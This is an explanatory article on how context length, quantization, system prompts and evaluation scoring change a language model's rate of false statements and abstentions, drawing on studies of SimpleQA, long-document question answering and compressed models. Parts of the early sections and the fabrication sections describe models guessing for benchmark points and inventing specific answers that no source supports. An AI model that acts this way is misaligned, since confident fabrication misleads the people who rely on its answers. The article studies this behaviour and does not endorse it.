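# How deployment conditions change a language model's factual reliability

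## What is factual reliability, and what changes between a test and real use?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its factual reliability is how often its statements of fact are true, together with how often it declines to answer questions it can't answer correctly. Developers usually measure this before release on short, clean questions, with the model at full numerical precision and with working tools. People then use the same model on hundred-page documents, inside products that add their own instructions, on cheaper hardware settings, or in automated jobs that run for hours. These differences may change how often the model makes false statements, even though the trained model is the same. A deployment condition is anything about how a model is run that can vary in this way.

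### Why a model states falsehoods fluently

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on its context, which is all the text it can read at that point. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. No step in this process checks a finished sentence against the facts, and the model can give a sentence with the wrong date as high a probability as one with the right date.

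Language models make some errors far more often than others, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why using pet photographs. A program that sees enough labelled pictures can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels give each pet's birthday instead, no program can learn the task, because nothing in the picture predicts the date. Models seldom misspell because spelling is like the first task, but they make more errors about obscure people's birthdays, which are like the second.

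Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the analogy into a bound. They imagine a yes-or-no test: half the items are true statements from the training text, half are random errors, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

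error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate on the yes-or-no test) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's total probability on the statements it rates as valid departs from their true share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since every right date has 364 wrong ones. One consequence concerns facts that appear only once: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals recur constantly, and models rarely miss them, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of this work in Nature.

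The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Developers then train them further, partly to reduce such errors, so a released model can do better than the bound. It can also make errors that the bound doesn't predict. For example, models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles are mentioned many times in the training text. The 2026 paper suggests this may come from the way a neural network stores titles.

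Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors survive later training because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that admits ignorance has none. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is that training on human ratings rewards agreement, which raters like. The second is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. OpenAI nevertheless denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can always abstain. This conflicts with Xu's proof less than it seems to, because Xu's definition of hallucination counts any mismatch with the right answer, presumably including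 "I don't know".

### Errors about the world and errors about a document

Researchers separate errors that contradict the prompt from errors that contradict the outside world. Kalai and colleagues give an example of each. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has only one. They also asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

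The distinction matters for deployment because many products give the model a document and ask about its contents. Grounding is the ability to correctly extract a fact that the supplied documents contain. Fabrication is a specific answer about something that does not exist or is not in the source, such as the amount of a pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word more broadly, for any answer given without the knowledge to support it, which would include the three birthdays. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) tested whether models that are good at grounding are also good at avoiding fabrication. He used a program that fills a database with invented facts and writes documents such as leases from it by template, so the answer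 to every question is known in advance. Some of the 33 models excelled at finding facts but still made up facts that were absent. Roig's documents are synthetic, and he presents success on them as necessary for real work but does not claim that it is sufficient.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

An abstention is a response that declines to give a specific answer, for example by saying that the information is not available. A score that reports only the share of right answers doesn't separate abstentions from wrong answers. It can therefore miss a large difference between models, as in OpenAI's comparison of two small models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

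By accuracy alone the older model wins by two points. Its error rate, however, is nearly three times as high. Among the questions each model attempted, o4-mini was right on 24 out of 99, or about 24%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 22 out of 48, or about 46%. In general,

error rate = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that are wrong

which gives 0.99 × 0.76 = 75% for the first model and 0.48 × 0.54 = 26% for the second. A deployment condition can act on either factor. It can change what the model has to go on, or it can change how willing the model is to answer.

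These are two different models, so comparing them cannot show that a condition alone changes a model's willingness to answer. A rerun in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues can, because it used the same model and questions both times. They gave GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions unchanged, then with a line added to each stating that abstaining would earn nothing. Wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. If the model's results on the questions it had already answered did not change, it got only about 9% of the extra ones right (5.8 points out of 61.7), which suggests that most of its abstentions had been well placed. For o4-mini, which already answered nearly everything, the added line raised errors only from 76.8% to 79.3%.

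The other factor changes when a model gains or loses a source of facts. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of gpt-5-thinking, shows that 1.0% of the model's claims were wrong when it wrote short biographies with web browsing on. The companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, shows 3.7% with browsing off.

Accuracy among attempts is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a model can raise it by skipping hard questions. Measuring a condition's effect therefore requires the shares of questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and abstained from.

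### An error rate belongs to a model, a set of questions and a way of running

We can write the error rate as E(M, Q, C), where M is the model, Q the questions people ask and C the conditions under which the model runs. A benchmark fixes Q and C so that scores for different models are comparable. Each score therefore describes only one Q and one C.

The choice of Q alone can greatly change the number. For the hallucination tests in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI picked prompts on which its models were most likely to fail, and it warned that the results do not reflect how often errors occur in production. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning about conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. C is also harder to keep constant than it looks. In the rerun of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions, while OpenAI's own table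 had 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, its name for the same small model. Default settings or a later version of the model might explain the gap, which the paper on the rerun does not discuss.

Six conditions matter most in ordinary use. The model may have to find one fact in an input of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time but slightly changes the calculations. Sampling temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and the serving software can add small numerical differences. The operator may use the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message, to require short answers or a confident tone. Tools such as web search can fail, sometimes by returning a result that looks normal but is wrong or out of date. An agent, which is a model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and chooses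 the next step, may carry an early mistake through hundreds of later steps.

If an experimenter changes one of these conditions and keeps M and Q fixed, any difference beyond chance is the effect of that condition. Public release changes Q and C together, which is one reason error rates in production are hard to predict from a test.

### Per question, per claim, per response

SimpleQA counts the questions a model answers incorrectly. A longer answer contains many claims, so an evaluation can count either the wrong claims or the responses that contain at least one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that release, reports both measures for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted the claims and checked them. The figures are in the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

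| Model | Claims that are wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Models can rank differently depending on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. For example, o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o per claim but slightly worse per response. The unit also affects how large an improvement looks. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the error rate falls by 65% per claim and by 78% per response.

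There is also no formula for converting one column into the other. A gpt-5-thinking response has about 7.5 claims, and if each had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of responses would contain an error, but the figure in the table is 4.8%. Part of the gap exists because the response column counts only major errors while the claim column includes minor ones, and part probably exists because errors cluster in a few responses. The published numbers are not enough to separate the two effects. The grader also adds some uncertainty, since human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims, although OpenAI found on inspection that it had often caught errors the humans missed.

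Some benchmarks use another denominator. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all responses that are not correct, including abstentions. The newsletter writer karozieminski cites a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 on this measure, which means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time instead of abstaining. It does not mean that 86% of its answers were wrong. Calculated the same way, o4-mini's error rate on SimpleQA would rise from 75% to 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's would rise from 26% to 33%.

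### How many questions it takes to see a small change

Suppose a condition raises the error rate from 2% to 3% of questions. An operator who handles a million questions a day would send out 10,000 more wrong answers daily. In a test with 1,000 questions under each condition, the same change would produce about 30 errors instead of 20, and chance alone typically moves each count by four or five.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. When the two groups get different questions, it comes to

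n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. With error rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives about 3,820 questions in each group. A common shortcut, which replaces the first factor with 8 and uses the average of the two rates, gives 3,900. A test with 1,000 questions in each group would miss the change about 70% of the time. Higher error rates require more questions, and near 50%, detecting a one-point change takes about 39,000 in each group.

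All this assumes that the questions are independent, but often several concern the same passage, and claims within one response are similarly related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation in a score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A thousand claims from a hundred responses may therefore provide little more information than a hundred questions. Published results often ignore such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalyses one public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant.

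Asking the same questions under both conditions greatly reduces the number needed to detect a change in the error rate. Most answers will be right both times or wrong both times, so only the questions that switch between right and wrong add noise. If 1.5% of questions go from right to wrong and 0.5% go the other way, the error rate still rises by one point, but about 1,560 questions are enough to detect it. If the same rise comes entirely from questions going from right to wrong, about 780 are enough. This method is seldom possible with live traffic, because users do not normally ask a model the same question under two settings.

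## Does a longer context make a model less accurate?

In most tests, a longer context makes models less accurate, although some models lose almost nothing and others lose more than half of their accuracy. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 26 models on document collections of about 32,000 tokens (32K, or about 24,000 English words) and then on collections of 128K. The median loss of accuracy was 10.4 percentage points. The newest commercial models can find a particular passage in nearly a million tokens with few errors, but people also use models to do other things with long documents.

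### How a model draws on its context

A model draws on its context through a calculation called attention. Before producing a token, the model compares its current position with every token already in the context and computes a relevance score s for each. It then converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The model mixes information from the n tokens in proportion to these weights. Because the weights always add up to 1, every added token takes a little weight from the rest. Suppose one token holds the fact the model needs, and its score is 10 higher than each of the others. It receives 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 41% among 32,000 and 10% among 200,000. Real models repeat this calculation many times for each token, with different scores each time, and training can teach them to widen the gap between the scores of relevant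 tokens and the rest. The example shows how a longer context could make a model less accurate, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in real models.

Similar passages make the problem worse. If the question is about the rent in one lease, the rents in fifty other leases may score nearly as high as the right one, and a longer input is likely to contain more of them. A fact's position may also matter. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models use information in the middle of a long input less well than information near either end. Training may be another cause. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) points out that training texts rarely connect distant passages, so a model gets little practice at using a fact from 100,000 tokens back.

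A model can also answer incorrectly after finding the right passage. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* cites work by Du and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy fell as the context got longer, even when retrieval was perfect.

### Changing the length and nothing else

The effect of length is hard to isolate because longer tasks are often harder in other ways. Adding up the rents in a set of leases, for example, takes more arithmetic when there are more leases. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber kept the question and answer fixed and added only irrelevant text. All three work at Chroma, which sells software that retrieves relevant passages so that a model can work from a shorter input. Chroma benefits from evidence that long inputs do harm, but it published its code so that others can repeat the experiments.

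One study tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, by hiding a sentence containing the answer in a collection of essays or research papers at eight text lengths. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the hidden sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. The stronger models answered the same questions well in short texts, so the questions were not too hard for them.

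The best evidence for competition comes from Hong and colleagues' tests with distractors, which are sentences that resemble the answer. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor was advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the context got longer. The models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which left its length and topic unchanged. The researchers have no definite explanation for this.

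If competition between passages lowers accuracy, removing the competing passages should help. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1, whose accuracy showed no measurable loss up to 32K tokens but declined beyond that. A filter that passed on only the most relevant passages kept accuracy fairly stable, as long as it let enough of them through. The test had only 100 questions, and even the largest benefit, at 512K tokens, could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). Filtering also shortens the input, so even a real benefit would not prove that competition caused the decline.

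In a more realistic test, Hong and colleagues asked 306 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Each model received either a long history, averaging about 113K tokens, or only the relevant parts, averaging about 300 tokens. Every model family did better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they abstained. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the chats did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although they did. A long context can therefore lower accuracy without adding many false statements. In the distractor tests, however, GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

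### Where the facts lie

Hong and colleagues also moved the hidden sentence to 11 positions and found no notable effect. But *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that two recent language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were both least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the text. The models answered simple questions about texts of 4K to 16K tokens.

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) studied the effects of both input length and the position of facts within the input. They condensed Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* to between 10% and 100% of the longest input the model accepts, and inserted invented facts so that the models could not answer from memory. The facts were together in one paragraph, at one of ten depths in the text. Each 30-question quiz tested whether a model could find a stated fact, draw an inference and avoid inventing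 things. The table compares each model's average score over all lengths with its score at the longest, using an ordinary prompt with no instruction against inventing answers.

| Model | Longest input | Facts found | Inferences right | Fabrication avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1M | 98.4% → 99.0% | 98.5% → 98.0% | 86.5% → 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128K | 99.4% → 99.0% | 93.6% → 92.0% | 86.7% → 84.0% |
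| GPT-5-mini | 272K | 96.4% → 89.0% | 95.8% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175K | 78.7% → 68.0% | 58.5% → 48.0% | 83.2% → 78.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 barely changed with longer contexts. GPT-5-mini lost 7 to 8 points on finding facts and drawing inferences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more than 10. Fabrication changed less than fact-finding or inference. The averages include the longest inputs, so the full drop from short to long is somewhat larger than the table shows. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also sensitive to where the facts appeared in the text. GPT-5-mini found only about 80% of the facts when they were halfway through, and Claude Haiku 4.5 drew only about half of the inferences correctly when the facts were near the middle.

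The researchers then scattered ten facts through the longest input in nine different patterns. GPT-5-mini found all ten when most were near the beginning or the end, and none in one pattern that concentrated them in the middle. The reported p-value for this difference is about 1 in 100,000, but the calculation treats the ten questions as independent, even though they all concern one text and a single misreading could produce all ten failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 got at most 20% of the inferences right even when the facts were at the two ends, where position should have helped. This suggests that scattering itself lowers accuracy. GPT-5-mini graded all the answers, including its own.

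### Inputs longer than the training examples

The evidence on training length is less direct, because it comes from a test of how well models compress text, which reflects their ability to predict words rather than their factual accuracy. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) tested RWKV, a family of language models that keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other. All of them fell behind a Qwen model as documents went on. The gap widened by 0.41 to 0.65 percentage points for versions trained on stretches of 4,096 tokens, and by 0.33 to 0.55 points for newer versions trained on stretches of 16,384.

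Training on longer texts doesn't always help, either. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), as training windows grew longer, text prediction and multiple-choice answers from memory first improved and then got worse. Text prediction tended to level off or decline once the training window was 15 to 32 times as long as the test text. The distractor experiments tested competition directly, but the evidence on training length doesn't show that short training examples cause factual errors in long documents.

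### Fabrication in 35 models

Roig measured fabrication on a much larger scale. As in his earlier study, he generated the documents with a program. Software, rather than a human or a model, checked every answer. Some questions can be answered from a single document, and others require the model to combine several, for example by counting or adding. The rest have no answer in the documents, because they are about people or things that appear in none of them or about details that a particular document omits. The fabrication rate is the share of the unanswerable questions to which the model gives a specific answer.

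All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Roig tested 35 of them at 32K tokens, 26 at 128K and 11 at 200K, using only the lengths each model supported. He ran each model eight times at each of four sampling temperatures, and temperature affected the results far less than the choice of model did. The study used 172 billion tokens. The table shows each model's fabrication rate at its best settings, so rates in ordinary use would probably be higher.

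| | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Models that fabricated less than 10% of the time | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Lowest fabrication rate | 1.19% | 3.19% | 10.25% |
| Median of the 11 models tested at all lengths | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

Tests at 32K did not predict how GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next 80B would compare at 200K. At 32K, the two models had the same fabrication rate and nearly the same accuracy over all questions (93.3% and 93.9%). At 200K, Qwen3 Next was right on 83% of the questions, while GLM 4.6 was right on 38% and invented an answer about 70% of the time when there was no answer to find.

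Accuracy fell for 25 of the 26 models between 32K and 128K tokens of context, by 3 points for GLM 4.7 and by 28 points for Llama 3.3 70B. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly at either length. The 11 models that ran at every length lost an average of 11.8 points by 128K and 23.9 points by 200K.

Fabrication explains little of this decline in some of the best models, although Roig attributes much of the decline to it. GLM 4.5 lost 10 points of accuracy while its fabrication rate rose by only 2 points. Accuracy fell more on questions that require combining documents. Between 32K and 200K tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% to 61% on these questions, but only from 93% to 82% on questions about a single document. Longer inputs contain more documents to combine, so part of the lost accuracy probably comes from harder questions rather than length itself.

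### Why a model can find facts well and still invent them

At a context length of 32K tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions whose answer was in one document, but it invented answers to 50% of the unanswerable questions. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% of the single-document questions correctly and invented answers to only 3% of the unanswerable ones. The two models would score about equally on a test in which every question has an answer.

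To use a fact that is in the context, the model has to match the question to a passage and copy the right detail. To notice that a fact is missing, it has to recognise that even the closest passage doesn't answer the question. Attention alone does not provide this recognition, because its weights add up to 1 whether or not any passage is relevant. The most similar passage, perhaps another tenant's lease, can still receive a large share. The model must also have learned to abstain in such cases, and training that rewards guessing teaches it to answer anyway.

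Roig likewise concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from training. His main reason is that this resistance depends more on a model's family than on its size. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters fabricated 40%, 50% and 27% of the time, while GLM 4.5 and its smaller relative GLM 4.5 Air both stayed below 4%. He inferred the role of training from these results and did not examine how the developers trained the models.

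A model can also lose its resistance to fabrication as the input grows. Between 32K and 200K tokens, GLM 4.6's accuracy on single-document questions fell from 95% to 58%, while its fabrication rate rose tenfold.

### How far these results reach

The lowest fabrication rates at 32K, 128K and 200K tokens (1.19%, 3.19% and 10.25%) exaggerate the effect of length because they don't all come from the same model. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at 32K and 128K, but its context window is too short for 200K. Among the 11 models that could run at all three lengths, the lowest rate rose only from 7.0% to 8.0% and then to 10.3%. The median rate for these 11 models, which is more informative, hardly changed between 32K and 128K but almost doubled by 200K.

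Seven of the 26 models fabricated less at 128K than at 32K. Some of the changes are small enough to be noise, since the rate for Qwen3 235B differed by 2.4 points between two servers of the same type. If we ignore changes smaller than 2.5 points, 14 models fabricated more, 5 fabricated less and 7 stayed about the same. A lower fabrication rate may also come with other failures. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated 8 points less at 128K, but its overall accuracy fell by 10 points. GLM 4.7 is a better counterexample, because its fabrication rate fell from 16% to 10% while it lost only 3 points of accuracy, but at 200K its fabrication rate rose to 47%.

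Both sudden collapses, in GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7, happened at the edge of the model's stated window, which their developer, Z.ai, gives as about 200K tokens. Qwen3 Next, by contrast, natively accepts about 262K. Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, with stated windows of 1 million and 10 million tokens, lost less than 4 points of accuracy between 128K and 200K. But they had already lost about 20 points by 128K, so a large window did not prevent a decline. Running at the limit does not always cause a collapse either, since GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate of all at 128K, its full window. Roig tested no lengths between 128K and 200K, so his data cannot show whether GLM 4.6 declined gradually or only near its limit.

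The study includes no proprietary models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, and all its documents are in English. The tests on Balzac's novels covered three small proprietary models, and fabrication changed little with context length, but those tests used far fewer questions. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. He notes that nobody has replicated the results with a different method.

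### Errors near the end of long answers

As a model writes, its answer becomes part of its context, so a long answer lengthens the context even when the input is short. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models write summaries of up to 2,000 words from documents of 1K to 8K tokens. They split each summary into individual facts and used another model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported each one. With 8K tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.72 over the first four fifths of its summaries and 0.61 over the last fifth. The drop was larger in longer summaries. Between 1K and 8K tokens, input length had no consistent effect on the summaries' overall faithfulness.

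Yang and colleagues also scored summaries written by people, to test whether errors appear late because the end of a summary covers minor or less clearly stated points. The scores dipped in the middle but recovered toward the end, which suggests that late errors are not simply a feature of summaries. The researchers also found that Llama's attention shifted toward its own earlier sentences as the summary grew. Mistral 7B, whose summaries mostly did not get worse toward the end, showed no such shift. This fits the idea that the model gradually relies less on the source, but it is only a correlation.

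In a test with 7K tokens of input, Llama's score dropped by 10 points near the end of its summaries. The drop was 2 points when Llama summarised the document in separate chunks and then merged the results. However, the scoring compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time, so a correct statement that draws on several pieces may get a low score. Such statements may be more common near the end of a summary, where a writer draws conclusions.

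### Models with million-token windows

Several commercial models now accept a million tokens, including Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, November 2026). They quickly got better at finding information in such long inputs during the year. A common test called MRCR places several similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to retrieve the response to one of them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a post on a personal website, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76% at a million tokens on the version with eight requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports that the model scored 96.3% on inputs of 512K to 1M tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256K to 512K tokens.

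Scores are lower when the model has to work something out from the whole input. In GraphWalks, for example, the model must follow links through a large network from a given starting point. Agentpedia, a website that cites Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this task at 256K tokens and 79.4 at 1M. Hong and colleagues point out that the network grows with the input, so the task also gets harder.

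Harder tasks can lower a model's accuracy even when the context length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic tasks of 128K tokens. Several did well on the basic versions, but performance fell steeply as the tasks got harder.

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, separated recall from what they call state tracking, in which the model must apply a long series of changes to reach the answer. One task describes balls under cups, lists many swaps and asks where the balls end up. At 512K tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models were close to perfect on recall. But on the cup task and two similar ones, they were often no better than simple guessing strategies. Code would make these puzzles easy, but many real tasks have no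 such shortcut, so the researchers told the models not to use it.

Smaller models show the same split at much shorter lengths. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B retrieved a fact perfectly in contexts of up to 28K tokens, but its accuracy at following a variable through six steps fell to about 30% by 16K.

MRCR scores are therefore a poor guide to other uses of a long document, including questions the document doesn't answer. The requested passage is always present in MRCR, so GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% doesn't measure how often the model would invent a missing passage, which is the error GLM 4.6 made at 200K.

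## Does quantization make a model lose facts or answer less truthfully?

Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 usually has almost no effect on the facts it can recall, and using 4 bits typically lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. At 2 bits, the result depends heavily on the method, and some models lose nearly everything while others lose little. Individual answers can also change more than overall accuracy does, because a compressed model may get some questions right that the original got wrong, and vice versa.

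### How quantization rounds a weight

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so each has fewer possible values. The software divides the weights into groups, often of 128, and the simplest method spaces the allowed values evenly over each group's range.

Suppose the weights in one group range from −0.7 to 0.7, and one of them is 0.137. Four bits can represent 16 values, of which a common scheme uses 15, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The software then takes three steps:

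1. It divides the largest weight by 7 to get the step size, 0.7 ÷ 7 = 0.1.
2. It divides the weight by the step size and rounds the result, so 0.137 ÷ 0.1 = 1.37 becomes 1.
3. It stores the 1 in four bits, and stores the step size once for the whole group.

When the model runs, it multiplies 1 by 0.1 and gets 0.1, which is 27% too low. Eight bits allow whole numbers from −127 to 127, so the step shrinks to about 0.0055. The weight is then stored as 25 steps and becomes about 0.138, an error of 0.6%. Two bits allow only −0.7, 0 and 0.7 in this scheme, so the weight becomes 0.

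Each calculation in the model adds up thousands of products, so many of the rounding errors cancel out. The remaining error slightly shifts the probabilities of the possible next tokens. This can change which token the model chooses when two are nearly tied, but not when one is much more likely than the others.

### Weights, activations and the stored context

An operator can compress weights, activations or the key-value cache. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes for a particular input. The key-value cache stores some of these results for every token in the context so the model does not have to recompute them. The cache grows with the input, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Through a Compressed Lens* that it often takes up more memory than the weights. The label W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

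These are the methods that appear most often in the research:

| Method | What it compresses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | Usually weights | Rounds each number separately, as in the example |
| GPTQ | Weights | Works through the model layer by layer, using estimates of which rounding errors matter most |
| AWQ | Weights | Protects the weights that multiply the largest activations |
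| LLM.int8() | Weights and activations | Uses 8 bits but keeps a few unusually large values in 16 |
| SmoothQuant | Weights and activations | Evens out unusually large activations before rounding |
| FP8 | Weights and activations | Uses an 8-bit format whose values lie closer together near zero |
| AQLM | Weights | Replaces small groups of weights with entries from a learned list, often at 2 bits per weight |

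The software library bitsandbytes implements LLM.int8() and also offers 4-bit formats.

### The same accuracy with different answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after compression. Fifty answers go from right to wrong and fifty go from wrong to right. Accuracy has not changed, but 100 answers, or 10%, have flipped.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips as a measure of how compression changes language models. They compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with versions compressed in six ways. Accuracy on seven tasks typically changed by 2% or less, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused almost no flips.

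The numbers of right answers lost and gained through quantization roughly balance, even though a wrong answer that changes often becomes another wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, this gap averaged 0.76 when Llama 2 70B was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and a 4-bit version changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones.

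The gains and losses only roughly balance. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model's accuracy on MMLU at 63%. At that accuracy, the 4-bit version would lose about 32 right answers per 1,000 questions and change about 49 wrong ones. If a third to a half of those 49 became right, the model would gain 16 to 24 right answers, for a net loss of about one percentage point.

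Lucky gains should be rarer when the model must answer without seeing any options. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports such a test, with 2,000 trivia questions and 4-bit activations. Even with the best settings, each model lost 139 to 164 right answers and gained only 44 to 58, a net loss of 4 to 6 percentage points.

Quantization most often changes answers that the original model was uncertain about. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 10 models with 50 quantized versions of them. Answers the original model was very uncertain about changed 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones, and 4-bit versions changed 4 to 6 times as many answers as 8-bit versions. Training models to be less certain before quantizing them made more answers change, which suggests that uncertainty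 is a cause. The questions concerned social bias, so the ratios may differ for facts, but the results agree with the probability gaps on MMLU.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that the average share of probability that moves between tokens predicts how often the top token changes. This share is half the sum of the absolute changes in all token probabilities. Across 802 altered copies of 19 open models, the two rates were about equal. If 5% of the probability moves on average, for example, the top token changes at about 5% of positions. Many of these changes affect only the wording, so the measure does not predict how many statements become false.

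### Recall of facts at 8 and 4 bits

Wang and colleagues tested recall directly with 9,696 short queries, such as who a person's father is or what position an athlete plays. They used four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, measured in billions of parameters (B), which are essentially the model's weights. The table shows the share of queries answered correctly.

| Size | Uncompressed | 8-bit, two methods | 4-bit bitsandbytes | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ |
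|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 63.3% | 63.0–63.2% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.1% |
| 14B | 73.1% | 73.0–73.1% | 70.3% | 70.6% | 25.2% |
| 32B | 72.5% | 72.4% | 70.5% | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| 72B | 78.3% | 78.2–78.3% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% |

The largest loss at 8 bits was 0.24 points, which could easily be due to chance. At 4 bits, the two smaller models lost 2.5 to 3.2 points. The two larger ones lost 1.0 to 2.0 points, except that the 14B model lost 48 with GPTQ.

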